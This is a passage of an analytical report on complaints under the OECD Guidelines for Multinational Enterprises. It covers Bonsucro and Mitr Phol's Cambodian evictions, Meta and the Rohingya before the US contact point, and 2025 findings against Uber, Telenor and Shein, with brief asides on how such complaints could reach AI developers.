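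The UK National Contact Point decided, in one paragraph of its initial assessment of 25 September 2019, that the OECD Guidelines applied to Bonsucro "as a company with member organisations established in more than one country". It relied on the Guidelines' loose definition of a multinational.

The result seems right, but the Swiss reasoning is better. Taken literally, the British test would cover almost any international club that had registered as a company. The Swiss test explains why Bonsucro should be answerable, because Bonsucro sells the use of its good name. An AI industry body might do the same if it charged developers fees and vouched for their safety practices. *Accountability beyond Corporations*, Carolei's study of Norwegian, Swiss and British complaints, likewise concludes that the OECD Guidelines apply only to certain types of non-profit.

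Bonsucro's second preliminary objection was that the evictions predated the 2011 human rights chapter. The contact point agreed that it could not judge Bonsucro's conduct before September 2011. But it said the new chapter applied if harm remained unrepaired after that date and Bonsucro knew about it and could address it. Bonsucro's board had faced a similar question about dates and reached the opposite conclusion.

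### What the contact point found

Mediation by video and telephone began in January 2020 and failed that May, so the UK National Contact Point examined the complaint itself. In its final statement, it found that Bonsucro had failed in two respects when it readmitted Mitr Phol in 2015.

The first failure was in due diligence. Bonsucro said its checks suited its size, since in 2011 it had only five staff and an income of £680,000. The contact point answered that most organisations can manage basic desk research. Press reports had linked Mitr Phol to Cambodia since February 2010, and Bonsucro had itself received the 2011 complaint. Bonsucro also argued that due diligence would become pointless if companies had to be perfect before they joined. This was a reasonable point, but the contact point wanted to know what minimum Bonsucro required on human rights, and Bonsucro gave no information about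 one. New members promised to follow the code and filled in a self-assessment, but Bonsucro did not explain how it checked their answers.

Second, Bonsucro failed to make adequate use of its influence. The contact point accepted that Bonsucro could not have influenced Mitr Phol before the company was a member. In 2015, however, Bonsucro could have refused to readmit Mitr Phol or readmitted it with conditions. Bonsucro said it had been satisfied that Mitr Phol had cut its ties to Cambodia and had commissioned an independent review of its time there, but it gave the contact point no evidence of this or of how it had checked.

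The other two allegations did not lead to findings against Bonsucro. The complainants had said that Bonsucro lacked a proper human rights policy, because its standard defined human rights almost entirely as labour rights and ignored forced evictions. The contact point examined a new code of conduct, adopted in April 2020, instead of the old one, and found that the new code met the OECD Guidelines. Bonsucro avoided a possible finding by improving its policy after the complaint, much as BP had by withdrawing its advertisements. This is less troubling because a better policy was one of the things the complainants wanted.

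The last allegation was that Bonsucro lacked an effective way of handling complaints. The contact point rejected it without deciding whether the process had worked for the villagers. It reasoned that the provision on remedy did not apply because Bonsucro had not caused or contributed to the evictions. It added that, under OECD guidance, such bodies should hear complaints about their own activities but need not provide channels for resolving disputes between victims and members. The complainants had cited a UN principle that industry initiatives should ensure effective complaint channels, but the contact point did not address it in its reasoning on this allegation. It also read the provision on remedy more strictly than in the Gamma complaint, where it found a breach without establishing that Gamma had caused or contributed to any harm.

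So the Bonsucro case is a weaker precedent for outside review of how an industry body handles complaints than of how it admits members. The Swiss complaint about the RSPO is a more useful precedent for reviewing complaint handling. Two communities in Indonesian Borneo had been waiting since 2012 for the RSPO to resolve their land dispute with the palm oil company Sime Darby. OECD Watch reports that the Swiss contact point helped the RSPO and the communities' representatives agree on an independent legal review, including who would pay for it, how to choose the reviewer and when it should finish. Reaching that agreement took about 17 months and required no finding against anyone, but it depended on the RSPO's willingness to cooperate.

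After the British contact point completed its final statement in June 2021, both Bonsucro and the complainants challenged its handling of the complaint. Bonsucro objected, among other things, that the contact point had in effect made findings against Mitr Phol, which was not a party. The contact point's review panel answered that a company whose conduct caused the alleged harm could not count as a "non-party" if the respondent had a business relationship with it. Bonsucro's concern was legitimate, because the contact point treated the evictions as established without hearing from Mitr Phol. But Bonsucro had not disputed that the evictions happened, and the Thai commission had already investigated them. The panel found irregularities, partly due to staff turnover, but none that affected the result. The contact point published its statement on 11 January 2022, 34 months after the complaint.

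It recommended only that Bonsucro "continually improve" its internal processes to ensure the highest levels of due diligence on its members. It did not ask Bonsucro to suspend Mitr Phol or to press for compensation. Bonsucro's *Response to final statement from NCP on complaint under OECD Guidelines* (2022) says that the organisation started revising its code, complaint process and admission checks at the end of 2018, before the complaint, and that the complainants declined invitations to take part in the consultations.

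### The follow-up and the settlement

In March 2023 the contact point began its follow-up, a step that many complaints never reach. Bonsucro described its new procedures. Inclusive Development International replied that they had made no difference to the villagers, although it acknowledged that Bonsucro had consulted it about another company's application. When the contact point asked for more information in September 2024, Bonsucro answered that it was keeping Mitr Phol's membership under review and encouraging members that did business with the company to use their influence too.

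In January 2025 the complainants and Bonsucro held talks outside the contact point's procedure. By then the lawsuit in Thailand was close to trial. Hoy Mai and another villager had filed it in 2018, and it was the first class action in a Thai court over human rights abuses in another country. Prachatai English, an independent Thai news outlet, reports that the plaintiffs wanted more than 300 million baht (roughly $9 million) for just 23 of the approximately 700 families in the class. The judges had rejected Mitr Phol's argument that the claim was filed too late and had set a date for mediation. Mitr Phol and the villagers reached an agreement on 18 February 2025.

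Few of the settlement's terms are public. Mitr Phol agreed to make a "donation" and support the community, which suggests that it did not accept liability. Inclusive Development International's *Displaced Cambodian families reach long-awaited settlement with Thai sugar giant* calls the sum substantial but does not disclose it. The company paid the families' trustee in May 2025, and the court dismissed the case that month. The joint statement in Inclusive Development International's *Cambodian families reach resolution with Thai sugar company, Mitr Phol* adds only that both sides are satisfied. None of these accounts mentions the return of any land.

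The trustee transferred the last payments to more than 600 families in April 2026, 18 years after the first demolitions in O'Bat Moan. The agreement came 14 years after the first complaint to Bonsucro and almost six years after the complaint to the contact point. Inclusive Development International says more than 2,000 families were displaced, so most of the people who lost land may have received nothing.

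It is uncertain how much the complaint contributed to the settlement. When Inclusive Development International publicly announced the settlement, it credited the lawsuit and pressure on Mitr Phol's customers, and did not mention Bonsucro. But it had told the contact point that April that Bonsucro's "eventual engagement contributed to the resolution of the case". It later told OECD Watch that the follow-up had given it an opportunity to press Bonsucro just as the court ordered mediation. The organisation had spent 14 years criticising Bonsucro and had little reason to flatter it, although it did have an interest in showing that its own strategy had worked. Most likely, the prospect of a trial led Mitr Phol to negotiate, and Bonsucro and the buyers then made it harder for the company to leave without an agreement.

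The UK National Contact Point published its follow-up statement on 29 October 2025, eight months after the settlement. It was satisfied that Bonsucro had carried out the recommendation, but said that the results of its monitoring of Mitr Phol "remain unclear". Bonsucro still had no minimum threshold that members had to meet.

### Does this punish the bodies that set standards?

One objection to the complaint is that it led to an official finding against a small non-profit that was trying to improve the sugar industry. A sugar company that evicts villagers and never joins a scheme faces no complaint of this kind. Standards bodies might respond by promising less, and their members might leave as soon as someone complains, as Mitr Phol did in 2011.

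The risk that members will leave is real, and the contact point could do nothing about it. But the finding faulted Bonsucro for readmitting a company without adequate checks despite already having a serious complaint on file, not for having a standard or admitting an imperfect company. Bonsucro can charge for membership because companies benefit from it, which is presumably why Mitr Phol came back. If the scheme does not check its members, careless companies get the same benefit, which is unfair to those that took the standard seriously.

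Villagers also have some recourse against non-members. A buyer's duty of due diligence covers its suppliers whether or not they belong to a scheme, so villagers can complain about one of the company's customers in an adhering country. They can also sue, as the Cambodian families did. But a contact point would put little pressure on a company that has joined no scheme and sells mainly to buyers outside the adhering countries.

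The objection is stronger against what the complainants wanted next. David Pred, the director of Inclusive Development International, said in its *Sustainable sugar group Bonsucro ignored rights abuses by member, UK body finds* that the only credible choice was to end Mitr Phol's membership immediately. If Bonsucro had done so in 2022, it could not have kept that membership under review three years later, when its influence apparently helped. A threat of expulsion works only if the scheme is willing to carry it out, but a scheme can threaten only companies that are still members.

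## Meta and the Rohingya: a complaint passed from Ireland to the United States

In December 2021, 16 Rohingya refugees complained to the Irish contact point about Facebook's role in the violence that drove their people out of Myanmar. Ireland transferred the complaint to the United States in June 2022, and no outcome is public. Most frontier AI developers are American, so complaints about them would probably also go to the US contact point. It receives more complaints than any other contact point, had only two to three full-time staff in 2025, and does not determine whether companies have followed the OECD guidelines.

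### What the refugees alleged

On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The army responded with mass killings and sexual violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority most of whom Myanmar refuses to recognise as citizens. About 750,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The US government has since called the army's actions genocide.

By then Facebook was the main source of news for many people in Myanmar. It had about 10 million users there in 2016, according to Amnesty International's *Submission to the Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025). Soldiers and nationalist groups used it to portray the Rohingya as terrorists and illegal immigrants. A UN fact-finding mission said Facebook played a "significant" role in spreading the hate speech behind the violence, according to OECD Watch's summary of the complaint.

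Victim Advocates International, which works with survivors of mass atrocities, helped the refugees file on 9 December 2021. They alleged four failures by Facebook's owner, now called Meta:

- It did not carry out adequate due diligence on its business in Myanmar.
- It contributed to the abuses of 2017 through what it did and what it failed to do.
- It had no policy commitment to human rights in 2017, and the one it later adopted does not meet the OECD Guidelines.
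- It has not provided a remedy.

The allegation about due diligence has the best support. Amnesty says activists and researchers warned Meta's staff every year from 2013 to 2017 that Facebook could contribute to mass violence in Myanmar, and that some warned of genocide. In April 2018 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that the company planned to hire "dozens" of Burmese speakers to moderate posts, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. If Meta still needed to hire dozens eight months after the massacres began, it presumably had too few in 2017.

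The evidence that Facebook contributed to the violence is more mixed. The complaint cites researcher Raymond Serrato's analysis of about 15,000 posts by supporters of a hard-line nationalist movement. Interactions in their 55,000-member group tripled around 24 and 25 August 2017. This shows that people used Facebook to spread hatred as the violence began, but users could have produced such a surge without the company's help.

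The complainants also allege that Facebook's ranking algorithms, which decide what each user sees, showed hateful posts to more people than would otherwise have seen them. Amnesty International (2022) investigated this using internal documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen and interviews with Rohingya survivors and experts. In its later submission, Amnesty says Meta told investors that its algorithms did not cause polarisation, although an internal study had found that they did. That study is good evidence of what Meta knew about its algorithms in general, but weaker evidence of what they did in Rakhine State. The UN mission wanted an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

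The uncertainty matters because Meta would have a duty to help remedy the abuses only if it caused or contributed to them. The complaint's supporters say Facebook also ran targeted advertisements for the Myanmar military, but having an abusive customer would not in itself create that duty.

### A request for schools

Before they complained, Rohingya refugees in the camps around Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, asked Meta to pay for education facilities. These would have cost about $1 million, according to *Background Information on Rohingya Complaint with the OECD*, a summary by UUSC, an American human rights organisation that backed the complaint. The refugees say they spent three months preparing a proposal. Meta answered that it did not directly engage in "philanthropic activities" and that projects it supported generally needed a closer connection to its products or to internet skills. The refugees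 replied that they were asking for a remedy, not charity.

Their complaint asks for more than schools. They also want Meta to:

- give up part of the profit it made in Myanmar before the violence;
- examine the human rights effects of its whole business model;
- let its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts, deal with compensation as well;
- set up an advisory board that includes Rohingya representatives.

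The request for schools seems well chosen because it avoids the need to calculate what Facebook owes each of 750,000 refugees. Nobody could do that, although an expert in the Heineken complaint could calculate what a brewery owed 168 former workers. The sum requested is also tiny compared with the more than $150 billion that Rohingya refugees have sought from Meta in court.

Meta has acknowledged that it did not do enough to stop people using Facebook to incite violence but, according to Amnesty, has not accepted that its algorithms promoted hateful posts. In a statement on Myanmar, Meta (2023) said it had banned the army and army-controlled media from its apps in February 2021, and army-controlled businesses that December. It also said it was giving information to UN investigators. These measures may prevent some future harm and help convict the perpetrators, but they do nothing for people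 already in the camps.

### Why the complaint left Ireland

Myanmar does not adhere to the OECD Guidelines, so the refugees had to use a contact point in a country where Meta was established. They chose Ireland because Meta's subsidiary there, Facebook Ireland Limited, was responsible for Facebook outside the United States and Canada. They argued that it made and carried out the policies that applied in Myanmar. RTÉ's *Facebook whistleblower highlights Rohingya complaint at Leinster House* reports that Haugen promoted the complaint at a meeting with Irish politicians in March 2022. She described Ireland as a place "where global decisions are made", according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook fails to detect hate speech against Rohingya, report claims*.

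The Irish contact point consulted its US counterpart during the initial assessment. On 1 June 2022, almost six months after the refugees filed, the United States took the lead and Ireland moved to a supporting role. The OECD's database entry, *An NGO & a social media company*, omits the parties' names and gives no reason for the transfer. The most likely reason is that Meta has its headquarters in California, since the refugees wanted changes to the company's whole business model, which an Irish subsidiary presumably could not make alone.

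The transfer, however, left the refugees dependent on an office they had not chosen, with its own policies on secrecy and findings. The US contact point is also busier than the Irish one. It received 16% of all complaints between 2023 and 2025, compared with Ireland's 2%, although the OECD puts both in the same staffing band for 2025, at two to three full-time posts each.

Ireland might have handled the Rohingya complaint faster. In October 2022 it finished with a complaint about the consulting firm Accenture that was dated four days later than the Rohingya one, according to a list from Ireland's Department of Enterprise. But the Accenture complaint may have been much simpler, and Ireland would still have had to deal with Meta, which makes its main decisions in California.

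The United States also tries to pass complaints on. In December 2025, the US contact point told one complainant that its Japanese counterpart should take the lead, apparently because Japan was closer to the events. In *Follow-Up on Specific Instance Submission* (2025), an email sent the next day, the complainant accused the US office of "institutional non-performance". Only the complainant's side is public, but the US office seems to have applied the usual rule that the country where the problem arose should normally lead. The refugees could not use that rule to choose between Ireland and the United States, since their complaint arose in neither country.

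### Five years without a published decision

The OECD's database listed the complaint as "In progress" in November 2025, and OECD Watch's database still listed it as "Filed" in July 2026. Neither records a decision on whether the complaint deserves further examination. That decision should normally take about three months, but almost five years have passed since the refugees filed.

When the US government published a plan for responsible business conduct in March 2024, its contact point was only proposing to start listing pending complaints on its website and publishing summaries of its initial assessments. The lack of public news about the Meta complaint could therefore mean that confidential talks are under way or that nobody is working on it.

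Lawsuits may be part of the explanation. Three days before the refugees complained, Rohingya living in the United States filed a class action against Facebook in California, and a law firm announced a claim in Britain. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports on two women who want a full federal appeals court to rehear their case about the algorithms. Meta argues that the court need not revisit its interpretation of Section 230, a US law that protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post. In January 2025 Amnesty and two other organisations also asked the US securities regulator to investigate whether Meta had misled investors about Myanmar. Their submission quotes the OECD complaint.

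The lawsuits are a reason to offer mediation, even though a contact point might reasonably worry about interfering with a trial. Section 230 is a defence against legal liability, which the OECD Guidelines do not impose. Meta could agree to pay for schools whether it wins or loses in court. According to OECD Watch, the complainants saw great potential in a mediated settlement, partly because the children's education could not wait for lengthy legal proceedings.

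### Inside the State Department

The US contact point is an official in the State Department's economic and business bureau. The official also advises on corporate social responsibility, according to OpenSanctions' *U.S. National Contact Point for the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*. Accountability Counsel (2011), which helps communities bring complaints, wanted more than one bureau to oversee the office, to show that it was not "simply a tool of U.S. economic interests". The concern seems fair, since a bureau whose job is to advance American business may not welcome a complaint about Meta, one of the largest American companies.

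The office assesses complaints, offers mediation and may make recommendations, but it does not decide whether a company has observed the OECD Guidelines. Accountability Counsel's *United States* lists dispute resolution as the office's only function. The mediators have traditionally come from the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, an independent agency that mainly settles disputes between employers and unions. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) explains that the service has no regulatory power and, outside health care, cannot make anyone take part.

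### Strategos, the company nobody could reach

The US National Contact Point's *Final Statement* on Strategos (2024) shows how the office reasons. Three former employees of SOMINKI, a Congolese mining company, had complained in April 2023 on behalf of several thousand workers, alleging that the company had dismissed them all in 1997 without compensation.

It was their third complaint. The first, filed with the Canadian contact point in 2016, concerned SOMINKI's former majority owner, Banro, which later went bankrupt and moved to the Cayman Islands. The second, filed with the US contact point in 2021, concerned Gramercy, an investment firm that sold its interest in the mines while the complaint was pending. The third concerned the apparent buyer, Strategos Group, which was registered in Delaware and had a mailing address there, but had its office in Colombia. The US contact point considered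 the Delaware registration enough to bring Strategos within its remit.

The US contact point wrote to the Delaware address and emailed company officials, and its Colombian counterpart visited the office in Bogotá, but Strategos never replied. The US contact point did hear from a lawyer who said he was writing for an unnamed friend who represented the company. It asked him to put it in touch with Strategos, without success.

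The office then applied the OECD's criteria for an initial assessment. It accepted that the workers had substantiated their main allegation, because they had made it at least plausible. It also thought Strategos was linked to the problem through its purchase of the mines, and it knew of no other ongoing proceedings. But it rejected the complaint because offering mediation to a company it could not contact would be "pointless". It still recommended that Strategos talk to the workers and, where appropriate, do what Canada had recommended to Banro. It made no finding about how Strategos had behaved.

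The Rohingya complaint should easily meet this standard of evidence, but other parts of the reasoning are less encouraging. The British contact point examined the allegations against Vedanta after the company had refused mediation, whereas the US one stopped because mediation was impossible. The recommendations had some value, though Strategos may never have read them. Meta would be much easier to find than Strategos, but it could decline mediation.

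### What critics wanted, and what the government promised

Arvind Ganesan (2010) of Human Rights Watch told the State Department that its contact point was too passive. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he said that the office had issued a final statement in only one of the complaints he reviewed. The office often justified doing nothing by pointing to parallel proceedings, which is a worrying precedent for the refugees. It has become more active since 2010, as the Strategos statement shows.

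Other contact points reviewed the US office in September 2017, and their recommendations included improving its confidentiality practices. Accountability Counsel thought the report, published in 2019, left out too many of the changes that civil society wanted. Accountability Counsel and Inclusive Development International later asked for more transparency, a policy for protecting complainants from retaliation, and checks on whether companies keep the agreements they make in mediation.

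The US government promised much of this in its 2024 plan. Global NAPs' *USA* reproduces the relevant parts, in which the State Department said it intended to follow up closed complaints routinely, issue a policy against reprisals, and try to include recommendations even when a company failed to respond. It also proposed letting outside experts work alongside the mediators, which would help in a complaint about ranking algorithms or an AI model, since a labour mediator would not necessarily understand either.

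But ICAR's *Assessment of the United States 2024 National Action Plan* (2024) points out that almost none of the plan's 66 commitments had a deadline. The administration that made them left office ten months later. The Strategos statement, issued five months after the plan, did contain recommendations to an unresponsive company. It also used the 2011 criteria for initial assessments, partly because the procedures on the contact point's website still quoted them.

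### After the cuts of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service to shrink as far as the law allowed. The agency planned to cut its staff from about 220 to a dozen, according to Federal News Network's *Federal labor mediation agency cuts staff down to 'skeleton crew'* (2025). The new policy left six mediators and, in most industries, limited their help to disputes involving at least 1,000 employees. A federal judge struck down the policy on 30 December 2025, according to Proskauer's *SDNY Judge Says No to FMCS Mediation Cuts*.

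The ruling did not restore everything. FMCS's *President's Management Agenda FAQs* (July 2026) says that the service has concentrated on its "core statutory responsibilities" since early 2025 and has gone from eight properties to one office. It is unclear whether it still provides mediators for OECD complaints. Mediating between Meta and refugees in Bangladesh would be hard to describe as a core responsibility of an American labour agency. The contact point could presumably use private mediators instead if someone paid them.

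The State Department was shrinking too. It had reportedly lost around 3,000 employees by July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The contact point survived, with two to three staff. That year it organised between two and four promotional events and joined the team reviewing Norway's contact point. But it had fewer staff than the British contact point, which had more than three, even though it received the largest share of complaints, 16% of the total, and the British one received the next largest, 10%.

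### What a finding could add

Other contact points have judged technology and platform companies. In 2025 the Dutch, French and Norwegian contact points published findings against Uber, Shein and Telenor, with the Telenor findings concerning its departure from Myanmar. The US contact point's refusal to do the same weakens its position before talks start. The Dutch contact point could warn Heineken that it would investigate and publish a determination if the company left the talks, whereas Meta probably risks no more than some recommendations if it leaves.

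The American approach has some merit, because a company may speak more openly to an office that will never judge it. A finding also does not guarantee a remedy. The British finding against Gamma, for example, brought the Bahraini activists no compensation. But nearly five years of silence are hard to justify as a way to keep talks frank, especially when outsiders cannot tell whether the talks have begun.

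The Rohingya complaint is also unusually suitable for a finding. A contact point could compare the warnings Meta received with what it did about them, and decide on that basis whether it carried out due diligence. It would not have to calculate how much of the violence Facebook caused, just as the British contact point judged Gamma's precautions without proving a sale to Bahrain. If Section 230 keeps the lawsuits from trial, US courts may never decide whether Meta carried out due diligence either. The refugees could show an official finding to investors and legislators, and use it to press Meta again for the schools.

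## Uber, Telenor and Shein: findings against technology and platform companies in 2025

In 2025 three contact points found against companies that do much of their business through software or networks. The Dutch contact point found against Uber over how it treats its drivers, the Norwegian one against Telenor, a Norwegian company, over how it left Myanmar, and the French one against the online fashion retailer Shein over how it manages its suppliers. Unlike the American contact point, all three make determinations. None of the complaints ended in a full agreement.

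### Uber: blocked drivers and an unseen algorithm

The International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW), a federation of more than 20 drivers' organisations, complained about Uber on 6 April 2021. It alleged that the company had not carried out adequate due diligence on drivers' safety, earnings, hours or "deactivation" (blocking a driver's account). The complaint covered seven countries, including India, Nigeria and the United Kingdom.

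Although Uber is an American company, the Dutch contact point led the Uber case and the US contact point supported it. According to the OECD, the Dutch led because a Dutch Uber company signs the contracts with drivers in several of the countries, and those contracts send disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands. The Rohingya refugees had made a similar argument about Facebook's Irish subsidiary, but Ireland handed their complaint to the United States. A subsidiary that signs contracts with the people affected may be harder to dismiss as a mere branch office.

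Both sides accepted the offer of good offices but could not agree on terms of reference, so mediation never began. Biju Mathew, IAATW's president, said in its *Landmark Statement by the Dutch Government Recommends Uber Address Issues with Wages* (2025) that Uber had refused to take part and had instead signed "several secret contracts with unions". The OECD blames neither side in its account.

In its final statement of 21 May 2025, the Dutch contact point found that Uber had fallen short in three ways:

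- **Earnings.** There was a significant risk that drivers earned less than a living wage, which is enough for a decent standard of living for a worker and their family. Uber had not done adequate due diligence on this.
- **Deactivation.** Uber's practices did not meet expectations on transparency, non-discrimination and complaint channels. The contact point was particularly concerned about decisions made by algorithm and alleged racial bias.
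- **Engagement.** Uber did not sufficiently involve drivers and their representatives in decisions that affected them. As eri.kz's *Analytical Brief on Dutch NCP Cases* explains, messages sent to individual drivers through an app did not count, because engagement has to go both ways.

The contact point recommended that Uber choose a recognised method for calculating a living wage, adapt it to platform work and set a timetable for each country or region. It also said Uber should tell drivers clearly what behaviour could lead to them losing their accounts, and give them a proper way to appeal.

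No published account of the decision suggests that the contact point inspected Uber's software. It could judge deactivation without doing so because it treated the practice as a risk to drivers rather than a technical question. Blocking an account may be necessary, for instance after fraud or harassment, but it can also take away a driver's livelihood. Using AI to decide whom to block adds a risk of discrimination. A company that creates such risks should have safeguards, and drivers can tell whether they know the rules and have somewhere to appeal. Before complaining, IAATW spent more than eight months recording testimonies from members of seven of its affiliates.

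This is much the same approach that the British contact point took to Gamma's spyware, and it has the same weakness. The Dutch contact point did not establish that the algorithm was biased. Uber could adopt clear rules and a good appeal process while its software still flagged some groups of drivers more often than others, and the contact point might never know.

Courts and regulators can demand more. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain algorithmic decisions. That October, a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch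 privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026). The authority objected to automatic deactivations, including those for suspected fraud, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from its French counterpart, CNIL.

Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. The fine came from a separate investigation under European data protection law, and there is no sign that the OECD complaint prompted it.

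The contact point's finding is broader in one important respect, because it applies whether drivers are employees or self-employed. Dutch courts have argued over drivers' status for years, and in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling*. The contact point had no mandate to decide the question but did not need to, because due diligence covers workers under any kind of contract. Van der Neut (2025), in *Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed*, describes the finding as the first of a breach towards self-employed workers in such specific terms. He adds that drivers could cite it in court to help define vague legal standards, which may be its main practical use.

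### Telenor: selling a phone network to the army's friends

Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. That July, Telenor announced that it was selling its business there to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. Nineteen days later SOMO, the Dutch organisation that had advised Heineken's former workers, complained to the Norwegian contact point on behalf of 474 organisations in Myanmar. The contact point checked their names but did not publish them.

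The complainants alleged that Telenor had not done proper due diligence on the sale, consulted the people affected or disclosed enough about its decision. Their most urgent fear was that the army would get records of customers' calls and locations.

The complaint was filed early enough to prevent harm, but the procedure was too slow. The contact point accepted it within two months, and both sides agreed to mediation. Telenor then asked to wait until it had left Myanmar, because it feared for its staff. In December 2021 the complainants asked whether Telenor would hold back user data in the meantime, and the contact point left this to the mediators. Telenor completed the sale on 25 March 2022. The military government had insisted on a local majority owner, and the company that took that role, Shwe Byain Phyu Group, had close ties to the army. Mediation began in Stockholm in June, when the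 user data had already gone to the new owner. Telenor's fears for its staff were genuine, but a contact point has no power to suspend a sale while a complaint is pending.

#### A partial agreement and a disputed fund

The first round of talks still produced a memorandum of understanding, which both sides agreed to publish. They accepted that due diligence applies to the sale of a business and that every option Telenor had considered after the coup carried severe risks. Telenor agreed to pay for an independent study of the digital traces that people in Myanmar leave behind and how the army could use them. The parties would then explore a "digital security relief mechanism" to support people endangered by those traces. They hoped to reach a full agreement by October 2022, but the study was not finished until April 2024.

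The study described the mechanism as some kind of fund but left most of the design open. The complainants proposed a fund that would make emergency grants and support safer ways to communicate. They asked Telenor to contribute $10 for each former customer, or $180 million in total. They said the $10 was similar to what a customer had first paid for a SIM card and credit. Telenor objected that this departed from the agreed process and said the mechanism should only raise awareness of digital risks. The session planned for that spring did not take place.

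The complainants asked for far more than the $105 million sale price, so Telenor's refusal was predictable. But the awareness training it offered instead was inadequate, because training does little for someone whose records the army already has.

#### What the Norwegian contact point found

The contact point took back the complaint in September 2024 and examined it. The Norwegian NCP's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025), published on 11 December, concludes that Telenor's due diligence did not match the severity and likelihood of the harm.

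After the coup, Telenor complied with every request from the army for historical customer data. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that these requests covered 1,300 customers, a figure Telenor did not dispute to the contact point. The company said that its employees' safety always came first, and that anyone who deleted data would have risked execution. The contact point accepted that the danger was serious, but thought it improbable that protecting employees had ruled out protecting customers in all circumstances. It found no evidence that Telenor had looked for ways to reduce the risk to customers from these requests, or helped those most at risk.

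The contact point also found that Telenor should have reassessed the sale when it learned that M1 would need a local majority partner. Telenor did check Shwe Byain Phyu, including for human rights issues, but the contact point considered that it should also have reassessed the risks to customers. As far as the contact point knew, the contract with M1 did not require any human rights policies. The new owners acquired equipment for intercepting calls in real time, which Telenor had installed and tested but said it had never activated.

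The contact point's most persuasive finding was that, before the coup, Telenor had no plan for leaving Myanmar, although the army had never fully given up power and its demands for surveillance had been growing. With such a plan, Telenor might have stored less data and taught customers how to protect themselves. Once the army was threatening its staff, the company had few good choices left. The contact point did not decide, however, whether the OECD Guidelines had strictly required an exit plan.

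#### A part in remedy, without a price

The contact point did not decide whether Telenor's data had led to any particular arrest or death. It thought the data could well have been "part of a puzzle" that helped the army identify its opponents, but many other companies also held information about them.

Telenor's duty to help provide remedy depended on whether it had contributed to the harm or was only linked to it. The contact point said that giving user data to a military government that uses the data to monitor opponents may in general count as contributing. But it declined to say exactly where Telenor fell, reasoning that there is no sharp line between the two categories. In support, it cited the Australian contact point's follow-up statement on ANZ, the bank that paid Cambodian families its profit from a loan. Telenor had also already accepted some role in remedy by signing the memorandum.

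The contact point therefore expects Telenor to take an active part in remedy, in proportion to its contribution, and recommended that it help design and fund the relief mechanism. This sensibly avoids a question that nobody outside the army could answer. But the contact point named no amount, so the parties are not much closer to settling the dispute that ended their talks.

Telenor (2025) disagreed with several of the conclusions and stressed that the contact point had placed the main responsibility on the military government. SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale*, by contrast, overstates the result in its title, since the contact point's finding was about due diligence and did not address individual cases.

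Those cases may now go to court. In October 2025 former customers and relatives of people who had died gave notice of a claim for compensation in Norway. Telenor asked the contact point to wait for the outcome, but the contact point refused because it had almost finished and a court would apply different rules. The Australian contact point had been much more cautious about parallel proceedings in the labour-hire complaint, though it was still deciding whether to start examining that complaint.

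### Shein: a Singapore company within reach of Paris

Shein began in China, has its headquarters in Singapore and sells mostly Chinese-made goods. Neither country adheres to the OECD Guidelines. In June 2023 two French members of parliament nevertheless complained about Shein to the French contact point. They cited Greenpeace tests in which 15% of 47 Shein products exceeded European limits on hazardous chemicals. They also cited an investigation by the campaign group Public Eye, in which workers at Shein's suppliers described weeks of up to 75 hours. More broadly, they objected to a business model that put more than 8,000 new items online every day.

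*Intertwining legal and voluntary sustainability disputes*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the French contact point took up the complaint because Shein sold products in France, regardless of where the company was headquartered or incorporated. Shein had a large presence there, with 27.3 million monthly users by June 2025, according to Piel and Monteiro's *The French OECD contact point urges Shein to comply* (2025).

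Shein's business in France brought it within the contact point's remit, so the contact point could also consider how Shein dealt with its suppliers, including conditions in Chinese workshops that no contact point could have examined directly. A Chinese AI developer with customers in France could presumably face a complaint in the same way.

Shein agreed to talk, but the mediation consisted of one meeting at the economy ministry in Paris, on 17 February 2025. Ten days later the French NCP decided to move on to its conclusions. It adopted its final statement, *SHEIN in France* (2025), on 18 September and published it on 29 September.

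The contact point acknowledged that Shein had improved since the complaint by publishing rules for its suppliers, announcing climate targets and reporting on its audits. But it found that Shein was still not properly identifying, preventing and repairing the social and environmental harm associated with its products. It also found a "clear lack of progress" on disclosing how the group was run and financed. Steptoe notes that the contact point criticised audits designed to check whether suppliers obey domestic law, because the OECD Guidelines can set higher standards than the law does.

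Shein disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Retail Gazette's *Shein* (2025), saying that the process had not always been neutral and that the contact point had consulted only "known critics of Shein". This criticism may have some merit, since during the good offices stage the contact point heard experts from two French fashion industry bodies, which presumably represent some of Shein's competitors. Shein also complained that the contact point had faulted it under European laws that did not yet apply. That is a fair objection to any finding that Shein broke those laws, but not to a finding that it fell short of the OECD Guidelines.

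France's consumer authority also fined Shein companies €22.5 million, according to Retail Insight Network's *French watchdog fines Shein €22.5m*. Most of the fine was for order confirmations that left out details such as prices, delivery dates and the seller's contact information. The authority could impose a penalty because it had specific rules to enforce. The contact point could question Shein's whole business model, but could only recommend changes.

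### Delay, secrecy and follow-up

| | Uber | Telenor | Shein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point | Dutch | Norwegian | French |
| From complaint to final statement | 49 months | 52 months | 27 months |
| Talks | None, because the parties could not agree on terms | Partial agreement, then breakdown | One mediation meeting, no agreement |
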